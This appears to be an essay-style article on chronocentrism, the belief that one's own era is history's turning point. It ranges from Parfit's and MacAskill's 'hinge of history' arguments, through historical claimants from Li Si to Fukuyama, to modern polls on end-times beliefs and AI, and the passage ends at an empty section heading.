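# The recurring belief that one's own era is history's turning point

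## What it means to call one's own era history's turning point

Chronocentrism is the belief that one's own times matter more than other times. People who hold it often claim to be living at a turning point, a period whose events change later history far more than those of most periods. Prophets of the end of the world have made this claim, and so have economists, philosophers and people who build new technology.

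The best-known modern wording of this belief comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote "We live during the hinge of history" near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that the discoveries of the previous two centuries had made the world change faster than ever, and that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. If they acted wisely for the next few centuries, he wrote, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy.

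In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), the philosopher William MacAskill traces Parfit's view back to *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where Parfit wrote that the next few centuries "will be the most important in human ...". In a 2015 talk at Oxford, Parfit went further and suggested that this may be the most critical part of the history of the universe. He said there are probably no other intelligent beings in the observable universe, so only humans could start a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years, and "we could blow it". MacAskill points out that Parfit's books assert the view without arguing for it. The talk did briefly argue that a disaster such as a large asteroid could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, and that the danger will shrink once people have settled others.

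A recent version of this belief concerns artificial intelligence. On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists and bankers at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". Clark (2026) uses "singularity" in *Import AI 477* to mean a period in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace. As evidence, he said that AI systems had begun to contribute to long-standing mathematical problems, design viruses and drug candidates, and run laboratory equipment. He also described himself as both a narrator of developments in AI and an agent behind them, which matters for explaining why people come to hold such beliefs.

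### The word chronocentrism

The sociologist Jib Fowles brought the word "chronocentrism" into use in a 1974 article in *Futures*, defining it as "the belief that one's times are paramount, that other periods pale in comparison". Social scientists had by then learned to distrust ethnocentrism, the habit of treating one's own culture as the measure of all others, and Fowles found it curious that they did not notice the same mistake about time. He may not have been the first to use the word. Rafael Marques's *Prosápia Intelectual, Neofilia e Fetichismo Temporal* (2020), a Portuguese review of the concept, quotes a warning to biographers against "vicarious egocentrism and 'chronocentrism'", with a citation to Louis Gottschalk and colleagues in 1945.

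In a 1998 book about the telegraph, the journalist Tom Standage defined "chronocentricity" as "the egotism that one's own generation is poised on the very cusp of ...". He thought the telegraph had unsettled the people who saw it arrive more than any current invention unsettles people now. In *Chronocentrism*, Marc Bellemare connects the idea with the investor's phrase "this time it's different" and gives an example of the harm it might do. When the world's population reached seven billion, many commentators announced an era of famine. Bellemare argues that anyone who believed them would probably have been willing to adopt drastic population controls.

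The definitions do not quite match. Marques uses the word mainly for the habit of judging past societies by present standards, which is close to what C. S. Lewis called chronological snobbery. That habit differs from the belief that the present is decisive, since a person can look down on the Middle Ages and still think the present unremarkable. Marques is more useful on how people express the belief. Some see the present as the point when history's problems are finally solved, with only improvements to follow, and others see it as the eve of catastrophe. Both groups rely on words like "never" and "unprecedented", often without comparing the present with earlier times.

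Marques even considers it chronocentric to think that ours is the first society able to destroy itself, arguing that people at any technical level can push what they have past the point of survival. That is a fair reply about single societies, but it does not answer Parfit, who was worried about the whole species. Earlier societies that ruined themselves had no way to destroy every other society too.

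Fowles and Standage both used "chronocentrism" as a criticism, and Fowles called it a "misconception" in defining it. But some periods do matter far more than others, and the people who live in them are right to say so, whatever their motives. Calling a belief chronocentric therefore classifies it without settling whether it is true.

### Four different claims

Someone who says that we live at a decisive time may mean any of these:

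- This era is important.
- It is the most important era so far.
- It is the most important era there will ever be.
- It will bring a change as large as the industrial revolution.

Calling an era important means only that it is a turning point, and history may contain dozens of those. The economic historian Brad DeLong makes a stronger claim in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, where he calls the period from 1870 to 2010 "the most consequential years of all humanity's centuries". His reason is that humanity was still desperately poor in 1870, and some people are now richer than people in earlier ages could have dreamed of. This claim compares the period with the past, so other historians can check it against the record.

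Parfit's statements also cover the future, as does the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the arrival of machines more intelligent than people "probably the last challenge we will ever face". MacAskill restates the hinge claim in terms of how much good a unit of resources can be expected to do if spent directly at a given time. He knows of two views that might support the claim.

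According to the "time of perils" view, named after a phrase by the astronomer Carl Sagan, the risk of human extinction is unusually high now and will fall later if humanity survives. Its proponents believe the dangerous period began with nuclear weapons and will end when people become wise enough to control such technologies or spread to other planets.

Value lock-in is an event after which the values of those in power persist indefinitely. MacAskill associates the idea mainly with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They expect AI smarter than humans to cause lock-in, because the AI or the people controlling it could then direct everything that follows.

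A comparison with the industrial revolution is a claim about the size of a change, and it can be true of several eras. For example, more than 200 researchers and economists, including 15 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence open letter of 13 July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026). They wrote that AI could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Economists warn of AI’s impacts on economy, jobs*). Transformative AI is the term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The signatories used "may" and "could", and they did not compare this change with those of future eras.

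Calling an era the most important of all time is a stronger claim than calling it the most important so far, because it also rules out a more important era later. A change on the scale of the industrial revolution could be followed by a much larger one. A war that killed everyone would make its century the decisive one even without an economic transformation. Growth statistics might therefore support the economists' letter but give very little support to Parfit's sentence.

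The phrase "hinge of history" has more than one meaning. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, a reply to MacAskill, Andreas Mogensen (2022) notes that Parfit's hinge is a time when the survival of the species is in doubt. MacAskill's version assumes that humanity goes on to produce an astronomical number of people, so anyone who knew it to be true would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen adds that believers usually compare the present with the past. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, stresses that nuclear weapons made human-caused risks to our survival greater than natural ones for the first time. Someone deciding whether to spend money on the world's problems now or save it for later needs to compare the present with the future instead.

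The length of the "era" also varies. Parfit meant a few centuries, DeLong meant 140 years, and the economists' letter covers the next ten years. A longer period is more likely to contain any given event, so the claim that the next few centuries are decisive is more likely to be true than the claim that this decade is.

### Why every generation can be right about the past

Suppose that one could score the importance of eight successive generations, and that the scores (invented here) came out like this:

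| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Most important so far? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Most important of all eight? | no | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

While importance is rising, each generation that calls its own time the most important so far is correct. Suppose importance peaks in the sixth of eight generations. The first six could all make that claim correctly, but if all eight said theirs was the most important time there would ever be, seven would be wrong. If importance kept rising without end, every generation that said this would be wrong.

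This result depends on the trend in the scores. If the same eight scores were in random order, the chance that a generation beats all those before it would be one divided by its place in the sequence, so 1/2 for the second generation and 1/8 for the eighth. On average, fewer than three of the eight would set a record. Each would have a 1/8 chance of having the highest score of all.

Old quotations in which people call their own age the most important may therefore be correct. That depends on whether importance was rising at the time and whether the speaker meant "so far" or "ever". MacAskill thinks that influence over the future has risen, mainly because people know more and have better opportunities to act. If he is right, people today have good grounds for saying "so far", but the same trend gives them a reason to expect that their descendants will have even more influence.

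### Prior, evidence and posterior

Arguments about whether the present is decisive use a few terms from probability theory. The prior is the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. People often take a prior from a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true or events of a given kind have happened. The set of past cases used to calculate the base rate is called the reference class. The Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

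The calculation is simplest in odds. A probability of 1 in 20 is the same as odds of 1 to 19, and the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

Mogensen uses a party with 20 guests to show where a prior can come from. The host secretly admires one guest most. If you are a guest and know nothing else, you should give yourself a 1 in 20 chance of being that person, or odds of 1 to 19. In an invented extension of the example, the host asks you to stay after the others leave, which the host would do with probability 60% if you were the favourite and 10% if you were not. The Bayes factor is 60/10, or 6. The posterior odds are 6 to 19, which is a probability of 6/25, or 24%, so you are still probably not the favourite even though the evidence is quite good.

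Suppose next that the host's favourites have always been old school friends, and that you are one of only five such friends at the party. With those five as the reference class, your prior odds are 1 to 4, and the same invitation raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Only the set of people you compare yourself with has changed. Much of the dispute over the present era is about which reference class to use.

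It helps to have a sense of what ordinary evidence is worth. MacAskill puts the Bayes factor of a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance at around 3, and he cites a convention that treats 100 as decisive. (One of his footnotes defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation, both after the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds, and it equals the Bayes factor only when the prior odds are even.)

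### Which evidence bears on which question

Evidence of how common the belief is comes from historical texts and surveys. Old texts probably make it look more common than it was, because people who found their own age ordinary had less reason to write that down, and later readers have had less reason to quote them. Pollsters can ask people who would never have raised the subject themselves, but they can only ask people who are alive now.

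To test whether the belief is reliable, one has to compare what people said at the time with what followed. That record includes false alarms, turning points that contemporaries recognised, turning points they missed, and quiet years they correctly took to be quiet. If 80% of people at real turning points feel that they are living through one, and 40% of people in ordinary periods feel the same, the feeling is twice as common at real turning points. That is a Bayes factor of 2, which makes the feeling weak evidence of a turning point. If the two percentages were equal, the factor would be 1 and the feeling would be no evidence at all. A survey showing that the belief is widespread therefore cannot refute it, because the belief's value as evidence depends on how much more common it is at real turning points than in ordinary periods.

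Psychologists can use experiments to investigate why people believe their own era is history's turning point. MacAskill suggests two possible causes. Present events are easier to see than past or future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction more seriously may unintentionally overstate the danger. Evidence for such causes can support a debunking argument, which says that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has little to do with its truth. A successful debunking argument removes support for the belief, but it does not show that the belief is false or weaken independent reasons for holding it.

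How plausible the belief is now depends on the prior and on evidence about the present, such as figures on economic growth and on what AI systems can do. A long history of false alarms is a good reason to start with a low prior. But judging whether the singularity that Clark announced in Bangkok has begun also requires looking at how fast research is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI.

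## Past generations that believed their moment was decisive

In the third century BC, seven states were fighting for control of China. Li Si, a minor official who had studied government under the philosopher Xunzi, wanted a ruler worth serving and decided that Qin, the westernmost state, was likely to win. He arrived there in 247 BC and soon urged its young king to destroy the other six states at once. In the translation MacAskill quotes, Li Si called this "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warned that the other lords would recover and unite if the king let it pass.

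MacAskill uses the speech to illustrate how people overrate events that are close to them, but the example is awkward because Li Si was largely right. Qin began its main campaigns in 230 BC and finished them nine years later, after almost five centuries of division (Robert Eno, *The Qin Dynasty*, 2010). The king then took a new title, translated as "emperor". His dynasty soon fell, but the next one revived the title, and China's rulers kept it for another 2,114 years (Yuri Pines, *The Messianic Emperor*, 2013).

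Li Si was less convincing when he said that the chance would not come again. After Qin collapsed, most of the old states reappeared, and Liu Bang, the founder of the Han dynasty, defeated his last great rival in 202 BC, only 19 years after the first unification. Liu Bang's task may have been easier because Qin had shown that one ruler could govern the whole country. But thinkers had been calling for unity for generations, so someone else might have achieved it even if the king of Qin had ignored Li Si.

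Li Si also had a personal reason to call the moment decisive, and the king promoted him after the speech. In *Li Ssu*, a version of his biography on ArcGIS StoryMaps, he tells Xunzi before leaving that this is "the season of the travelling advisors" and that nothing is more shameful than a low position. The speech may not be in Li Si's own words, since it comes from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote more than a century later and knew the outcome. Michael Puett, in *The Creation of Empire*, warns that Sima Qian may have composed another of the speeches he attributes to Qin ministers.

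After Qin's wars of conquest ended, the First Emperor's ministers declared on a stone on Mount Yi that even the sage rulers of legend had failed to stop people fighting, but that now "Warfare will not arise again!" The emperor had weapons melted down and recast as bells and statues, and announced that his heirs would be numbered as the Second Emperor, the Third Emperor and so on for "myriad generations". Pines calls this a claim to have reached "the end of history". He thinks it was politically useful because the emperor was imposing Qin's laws, script and coins on the people he had conquered, who might accept these more easily as part of a new age than as foreign rule.

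Officials spread the message of peace widely, even inscribing it on the weights and measures that traders used. Many people may have believed it. Eno writes that the Chinese had waited for centuries for a sage to reunite the country and bring in a better age. But the First Emperor died in 210 BC, rebellions broke out under his son, and the dynasty fell within a few years. Before it fell, the Second Emperor had Li Si cut in half in the marketplace in 208 BC. Qin's conquest was a turning point, as Li Si had said, but it did not end war.

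### Predictions of the last days

Paul's first letter to the Christians of Thessalonica, written in about AD 50, is probably the oldest surviving Christian text. Some members of the church had died, and the others were afraid that the dead would miss Christ's return. Paul replied that the dead would rise first and that "we who are alive" would then join them, so he seems to have thought he might live to see Christ's return. In a letter to Corinth, he advised unmarried people to stay unmarried because time was short.

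In Paul's time there were probably only a few thousand Christians, but it was common among them to expect the end within their lifetimes. Mark's Gospel has Jesus promise that the present generation will not pass away before the end comes. By the time the second letter of Peter was written, perhaps fifty years after Paul, mockers were asking what had happened to Jesus's promised return. The letter answers that a thousand years are like a day to God.

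Paul's prediction that history would soon end was wrong as its first hearers would have understood it. Yet more than two billion people now call themselves Christians, and most historians would count the first century as a turning point because of what Paul and his companions started. Paul could not have given that reason, since he did not expect the new religion to have much time to influence history.

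Joachim of Fiore, an abbot in southern Italy who died in 1202, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Matthew's Gospel counts 42 generations from Abraham to Jesus, and Joachim reasoned that the age of the Son would also last 42 generations, or 1,260 years at 30 years each. He was wary of naming a date for the new age, but some of his followers settled on 1260. They were especially numerous among the Franciscan friars. One of these friars, Gerard of Borgo San Donnino, announced in 1254 that Joachim's books would replace the Bible. The chronicler Salimbene, another Franciscan, had also been a believer, but he later wrote that he gave up the doctrine when 1260 had passed and decided to believe only what he saw.

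William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in New York State, calculated the date of Christ's return from the Book of Daniel. The book mentions a period of 2,300 days, which he read as years and counted from 457 BC, arriving at about 1843. His followers later corrected the calculation because there was no year zero, and eventually settled on 22 October 1844. Historians usually estimate that he had 50,000 or more followers, some of whom left their crops in the fields.

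Most Millerites gave up when Christ did not return on 22 October 1844, but a minority concluded that Miller had been right about the date and wrong about the event. They believed that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven that day. Nobody can check this claim, unlike the original prediction. The Seventh-day Adventist Church, which grew out of this group, now has more than 20 million members.

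### New lands and new governments

In 1552 the Spanish priest Francisco López de Gómara dedicated his *Historia General de las Indias* to the emperor Charles V, telling him that the discovery of the Indies was the greatest thing since the creation of the world, apart from the life and death of Christ. He argued that the new lands were almost as large as Europe, Africa and Asia together, and that their animals, plants and customs were very different from those of the Old World. He also wrote that no nation had ever carried its language and weapons as far as the Spanish had, and that God had chosen Charles's reign for the discovery so that Charles could convert the inhabitants.

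López de Gómara was not a neutral judge. According to the John Carter Brown Library's note on *La istoria de las Indias*, he had close ties to Hernán Cortés, the conqueror of Mexico, and compared him with Alexander the Great. López de Gómara had never been to the Indies, but the critical edition, *Historia de las Indias (1552)*, notes that his book was a great success in Spain and abroad despite official bans from 1553.

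It is harder to say how many Europeans agreed with him. According to a 1971 review in The Spectator, the historian J. H. Elliott's evidence suggested that the New World had made very little impression on the minds of people in the Old. Arthur Slavin disagreed, arguing that the discovery had an "immediate and revolutionary impact" on political thought (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Both may be partly right, since a few writers could have changed their ideas about politics while most people gave the Americas little thought.

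López de Gómara's ranking of the discovery looks quite good now. European diseases and conquest killed a large part of the population of the Americas, crops and animals crossed the ocean in both directions, and most people in Latin America became Christians, as he had hoped. Carmen Gómez-Galisteo writes that the consequences lasted for centuries, though people did not always notice them at first. He was comparing the discovery only with earlier events, and it belongs near the top of any such list, even if farming or writing arguably mattered more.

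John Adams, later the second American president, wrote in the preface to his defence of the American constitutions, dated 1787, that the institutions Americans were making "will not wholly wear out for thousands of years". He thought that if the institutions began badly, they would never get back to the right path except by accident. Alexander Hamilton similarly warned in the first of the *Federalist* papers that a wrong choice by the Americans might be "the general misfortune of mankind".

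Adams has been right so far, in that the Massachusetts constitution he drafted in 1779 and the federal one that took effect in 1789 are both still in force. But neither is close to a thousand years old, and he was too pessimistic about correcting mistakes. The federal constitution protected slavery, and Americans abolished it by amendment in 1865, though only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), an earlier blog version of MacAskill's argument, lists the founding of the United States among past times that may have been especially influential. MacAskill thinks people at most of those times knew too little to recognise their chance, but he names Adams as a possible exception.

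In October 1793 the French revolutionaries introduced a calendar that restarted the count of years from the founding of the Republic in September 1792. The following May, their leader Maximilien Robespierre said that half of the world's revolution was complete and the other half was still to come. Some of their enemies thought the events just as exceptional. Edmund Burke, who hated the Revolution, had called it in 1790 "the most astonishing that has hitherto happened in the world". Many country people, however, ignored the new ten-day week and kept resting on Sundays.

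Robespierre's opponents guillotined him less than three months after that speech, and Napoleon brought back the old calendar in 1806. The Revolution failed to start a permanent new era, but it destroyed the French nobility's legal privileges and spread across Europe and Latin America the idea that a nation belongs to its citizens. Burke had only compared the Revolution with earlier events, and his judgement has held up better than Robespierre's.

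### Telegraph cables, atomic bombs and the end of the Cold War

When engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in August 1858, New Yorkers celebrated with fireworks that set fire to the roof of City Hall. President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship" between their countries. Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick, who published a history of the telegraph that year, wrote that it was "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist" now that all nations could exchange their thoughts.

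The cable stopped working within weeks, and engineers did not lay a lasting one until 1866. By then the Americans had fought a civil war, and France and Prussia went to war four years later. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since, as Buchanan hoped, although nobody can say how much the cable contributed. The enthusiasts were right that the telegraph was a great change, since it cut the time for a message between continents from more than a week to minutes. But they wrongly assumed that people who could talk to each other quickly would stop fighting.

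In 1946, the year after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, a group of American scientists published *One World or None*, a collection of essays whose contributors included Albert Einstein and Robert Oppenheimer. The book argued that no country could keep the bomb secret or defend itself against it for long, and that only international control could prevent a disaster. In 1960, the British novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years.

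No such war came in the next ten years, and there is still no world government. Snow was wrong to be certain, though the scientists' fear may have been justified. If the chance of a nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1946, the chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45%. Eighty years of survival is therefore only weak evidence that the risk was below 1% a year. The scientists were certainly right that the bomb had changed how destructive a war could be.

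Francis Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, published "The End of History?" in the summer of 1989. He argued that the world might have reached "the end point of mankind's ideological evolution", because no other system could still compete with liberal democracy as an idea. He did not mean that wars and crises would stop, and he thought many countries would take a long time to catch up. The essay became famous within months, partly because the Berlin Wall fell that November, but many readers thought he was wrong.

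Fukuyama recognised a turning point before most people did, and dozens of countries became more democratic in the 1990s. His larger claim, that liberal democracy was the final form of government, is more doubtful. The monitoring group Freedom House found that freedom declined worldwide in every year from 2006 to 2024, and China has become rich and powerful under one party. He could reply that no rival idea has yet won worldwide support, as communism once seemed likely to. But he could keep giving that reply for a very long time, which makes the claim hard to test.

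### How the claims turned out

The table sorts these cases by the strongest claim each person or group made. "Ever" includes claims that history was about to end or had reached its final form.

| Who | Strongest claim | Sense | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li Si, about 247 BC | A unique chance to unite China | Important | Right, though the chance came again |
| The First Emperor, from 221 BC | War is over for good | Ever | False |
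| Early Christians | Christ will return within a generation | Ever | False as first understood |
| Followers of Joachim | A final age begins in 1260 | Ever | False |
| López de Gómara, 1552 | Greatest event since creation, apart from Christ's life and death | So far | Partly right |
| Adams, 1787 | Institutions that will last thousands of years | Important | Right so far |
| French revolutionaries, 1793 | A new era for the world | Ever | Partly right |
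| Millerites, 1844 | The world ends on 22 October | Ever | False |
| Telegraph enthusiasts, 1858 | An end to hostility between nations | Ever | False about peace, right about a great change |
| Atomic scientists, 1946 | International control or catastrophe | Ever | Right about a new danger, the rest undecided |
| Fukuyama, 1989 | No successor to liberal democracy | Ever | Partly right, the rest undecided |

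The table has no row for comparisons with the industrial revolution, because most of these people lived before it or during it.

People who said only that their time was important, or more important than earlier times, did fairly well, while those who said that nothing as important would follow did badly. This is partly because later events can disprove the second kind of claim but can't confirm it while history continues. For example, if the Millerites had been right, nobody would be here to record it. The failures in the table are real, but no such table could include a confirmed success of the same kind.

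Li Si and Adams also helped make their predictions come true. Li Si told the king that he could unite China and then spent years helping him do it, and Adams drafted one of the constitutions he expected to last. Miller could do nothing to bring about the end of the world. It makes sense to trust a claim more when the person making it has some control over the outcome, but such people also have more to gain from being believed. The First Emperor was wrong about war, though he was at least as powerful as Li Si.

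### Ages that did not expect a turning point

Many people have thought about history without believing they lived at a decisive point in it. Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, believed that order and disorder alternate. The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius had as much reason as anyone alive in the second century AD to think his own time mattered, but he wrote that a man of forty with any sense has already seen everything that has been and will be, because it is all alike.

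Others believed they lived in an age of decline. The Greek poet Hesiod, writing in about 700 BC, thought he lived in the fifth and worst age of mankind, and wished he had died earlier or been born later. In Hindu tradition the present age is also the worst of its cycle, but it lasts 432,000 years, and only about 5,000 have passed. A person can hold either view and still think nothing done this century will make much difference.

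Pines writes that the Han emperors kept most of Qin's institutions but did not dare to claim that they had ended history, because they had seen Qin collapse. This suggests that a spectacular failure can make people more modest, at least for a while.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck thought the idea of an open future was fairly new. In *The Temporalisation of Concepts* he argues that Europeans experienced modern times as "a new time", and he connects the modern word "progress" with the openness of the future. His book *Futures Past* (1985) contrasts the "space of experience" (what people have learned from the past) with the "horizon of expectation" (what they think may happen). He argues that the two were close together for most Europeans before about 1750. A farmer who lived much as his grandparents had could expect his grandchildren to do the same, until God ended the world. After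 about 1750 change sped up, and, as the publisher Suhrkamp's summary of the book puts it, people had less and less time to gather new experiences and adapt to them.

If Koselleck is right, people before 1750 usually made a different kind of claim from later generations. Joachim's followers thought that God had fixed the course of history and that they had worked out their place in it. López de Gómara compared the discovery of the Indies with the creation and the life of Christ. Adams, by contrast, thought people could set the direction of the next few thousand years themselves and might get it wrong, which is much closer to what Parfit meant by a hinge of history.

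Koselleck's thesis is difficult to apply beyond Europe because of the Qin dynasty. Two thousand years before 1750, the First Emperor's ministers openly despised the past and filled their inscriptions with words for "create", "begin" and "for the first time". However, they promised a future in which nothing more would change, so they were proud of being new without thinking of the future as open. Koselleck was writing mainly about European languages, and his thesis holds up best as a claim about Europe.

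### Macaulay's complaint and Kermode's explanation

In January 1830 the British historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay reviewed a book by the poet Robert Southey, who thought England was heading for ruin. Macaulay admitted that he could not disprove the claim that society had reached a turning point and its best days were over. But "so said all who came before us", he wrote, and their reasons had looked equally good.

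Macaulay's examples of earlier alarm were all about public money. In 1640 people said that taxes of a million pounds a year would make beggars of them, and in 1660 they said the same of two million. Jonathan Swift was horrified by a debt of fifty million, and by 1783 statesmen were despairing over 240 million. The country had grown richer the whole time. Macaulay then imagined the British Isles in 1930, with fifty million people, better fed and housed than in his own day, and machines in every house that worked on principles nobody had yet discovered. The actual population in 1930 was about 49 million. He also imagined that everyone would travel by steam and that crops would grow on the top of Ben Nevis.

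Macaulay is often right about Southey, but "all who came before us" is an exaggeration, since he quotes a handful of Englishmen from a period of less than 150 years. He was also attacking only one kind of turning point, a change for the worse. Britain was in the middle of the industrial revolution, and the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened eight months after his review came out. Someone who told him in 1830 that society was at a turning point would have been right if they meant that growth was about to speed up. His rule of expecting past trends to continue worked well against predictions of decline, but it would have been less useful to someone in 1700 trying to foresee the railway.

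Macaulay thought people make this mistake because they assume the conditions they are used to are permanent. The literary critic Frank Kermode offered a different explanation in his 1965 lectures, published as *The Sense of an Ending*. He argued that people are born and die in the middle of a much longer story, and find this unsatisfying. The Kenyon Review's *Making It Stop* (2008) quotes the novelist Ian McEwan's summary of the idea, that people want "fictive concords with origins and ends", meaning made-up connections between their own short lives and the beginning and end of everything. Believing that the world is about to end gives them such a connection, because it places their lives at the end of the story.

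Kermode's theory would explain why Joachim's followers and the Millerites were so ready to find their own lifetimes in the Bible. It also fits the way believers often keep the predicted ending but change the timetable when a date passes. But Marcus Aurelius and the Han emperors were also born in the middle of the story, and they did not claim to be near its end. The theory describes a temptation that some people feel more than others. Explaining who gives in requires something else, such as persecution or a holy book with numbers in it.

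Kermode spoke when many people feared nuclear war, and Open Letters Monthly's *Seer Blest* suggests that this gave his lectures much of their force. He doubted that his contemporaries' sense of crisis differed from that of medieval people who saw armies in the sky. The two groups may have felt the same way, but nuclear missiles could kill people and armies in the sky could not, so a generation's fear doesn't show how much danger it is in.

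### Why a list of claims gives no frequency

The table can't show how often such beliefs are wrong, even though about half or more of its cases were, because each case was included for a striking claim that someone made. Writers who think that people exaggerate their own importance like to quote the Millerites, while writers who think that some people see clearly prefer Adams. A different author could choose ten other cases and get a very different result. Readers can't tell from the list alone whether it makes the belief look better or worse than it is.

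It is also unclear what to count. Even if there were 100,000 Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844, they made up about half of one percent of Americans. In May of that year, Samuel Morse sent the telegraph message "What hath God wrought" from Washington to Baltimore. Few Americans left any opinion on whether 1844 was a decisive year. A historian could count that generation as having made a false claim, a correct claim or no claim at all. Some turning points also passed without anyone making a claim that later writers could collect.

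MacAskill's 2019 post contains one of the few attempts to estimate how likely people would be to have strong-seeming evidence that they were at the hinge of history if they were not. If that had happened in only one of the past hundred centuries, he reasons, the chance would be about 1%, and having such evidence today would multiply the odds that we are at the hinge by 100, raising a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He calls the 1% conservative, and then names the times of Moses, the Buddha, Christ and Muhammad, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars, among others. Those alone fall in seven different centuries. At 7%, the evidence would multiply the odds by only about 14, raising the same prior to roughly 1 in 7,000.

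But MacAskill counts times when people could have had such evidence "had they thought about it", and he does not show that they did. Most people in the Buddha's time had never heard of him. MacAskill also chose the list knowing which events turned out to be important, so it leaves out the years when people saw convincing signs of something that never arrived. To get a real frequency, a researcher would have to choose the years or documents first and then record what people at the time said about their own age, including when they said nothing.

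## How common the belief is today

Polls avoid the selection bias of collections of old quotations, because pollsters choose whom to ask before they know what anyone thinks. The Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,156 American adults in April of that year, and 39% said that "we are living in the end times", while 58% said that we are not.

The answers varied widely by religion. Among Protestants in the historically Black churches, 76% said yes, compared with 63% of evangelicals, 27% of Catholics and 23% of people with no religion. Some of the nonreligious people who said yes may have been thinking of climate change or nuclear war.

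Far fewer adults, 10%, told Pew that Jesus would definitely or probably return during their lifetime. Even among evangelicals, only 21% said so, and half were not sure. Theology may explain part of the gap, since many Christians hold that the last days began with Jesus's first coming. Someone who believes that can tell Pew that we are living in the end times without thinking that the end is any nearer now than it was centuries ago.

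A more political wording produced a similar total. *Single-year change in views of democracy and society* describes a 2022 survey that asked 12,947 Americans whether "the chaos in America today" is evidence that we are living in the Bible's end times. About 43% agreed, but more than half of those agreed only "somewhat". The share of the whole sample that agreed strongly or very strongly was 19%, and it fell slightly to 17.5% a year later.

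The psychologist Matthew Billet, with White and other colleagues, surveyed 1,409 American adults for *End of world beliefs are common* (2026), asking about the end of the world without mentioning the Bible. Nearly a third believed that the world would end within their lifetime. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes this as a national sample, but the researchers recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people to compare them, and Jews and Muslims are each only 1 or 2% of Americans. Petrova's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (2026) reports that the nonreligious thought the end was further off than the religious groups did. The share in the whole population could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than a third, depending on how the sample's religious mix differs from the country's.

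The study is more useful for separating beliefs that other pollsters lump together. Billet and colleagues measured how near people thought the end was, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much they felt they could personally influence it, and whether it would be good or bad. These differences matter because people who think God has already fixed the date, as Joachim's followers did, are not claiming that the present is decisive in Parfit's sense.

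The researchers then asked each participant to consider one type of global risk, such as nuclear war or unregulated AI. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risk as more serious. Those who thought the end was near were also more willing to support extreme measures, including martial law and spending a huge part of the national budget on the problem. People who expected a divine power to cause the end were less willing. But most participants in every religious group thought humans would play some part in their own fate, which is closer to Parfit's view than the headline figure alone would suggest.

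People sound calmer when researchers ask them for a probability. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%, though the two countries' answers did not differ significantly. The mean in one of the American samples was 20%, because some people gave much higher numbers. These results don't necessarily contradict Billet's. Half a population could put the risk at 5% or less while many of the rest expected a catastrophe, and some people who say the world will end may mean the collapse of civilisation or the start of God's kingdom rather than human extinction.

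### AI compared with earlier inventions

In June 2025 Gallup, the American polling company, asked adults how AI's effect on society would compare with that of earlier inventions. Gallup's *AI* reports that 59% expected AI to have more impact than the smartphone, 57% more than the computer, 56% more than the internet and 52% more than the telephone. The poll compared AI only with inventions from the recent past, and not with printing, electricity or farming, which would have been harder to surpass.

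In the same poll, 49% called AI "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements" that people will learn to use for their benefit, and another 49% called it "very different" from earlier technologies and a threat. The even split is hard to interpret because each option combines an opinion about how new AI is with an opinion about whether it is good. Someone who thought AI was both very different and beneficial had no suitable answer. Among people who used generative AI every day, 71% chose "just the latest", compared with 35% of those who never used it. Using AI may make it seem more ordinary, or people who find it alarming may avoid it.

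In July 2026, the research firm HarrisX asked the poll question closest to the claim that AI is another industrial revolution. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports that 71% of 2,011 registered voters thought AI was the start of a new industrial revolution. The phrase was already a cliché, and some voters may have agreed because they had heard it so often. But the figure suggests that the economists who signed the open letter that month were saying something most voters already accepted.

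Two months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A person can reasonably be concerned about a 2% chance of extinction, so this does not mean that 73% expect extinction. None of these pollsters asked people to compare AI with whatever may come after it, so their figures can't show how many people think this is the most important time there will ever be.

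### The events people name from world history

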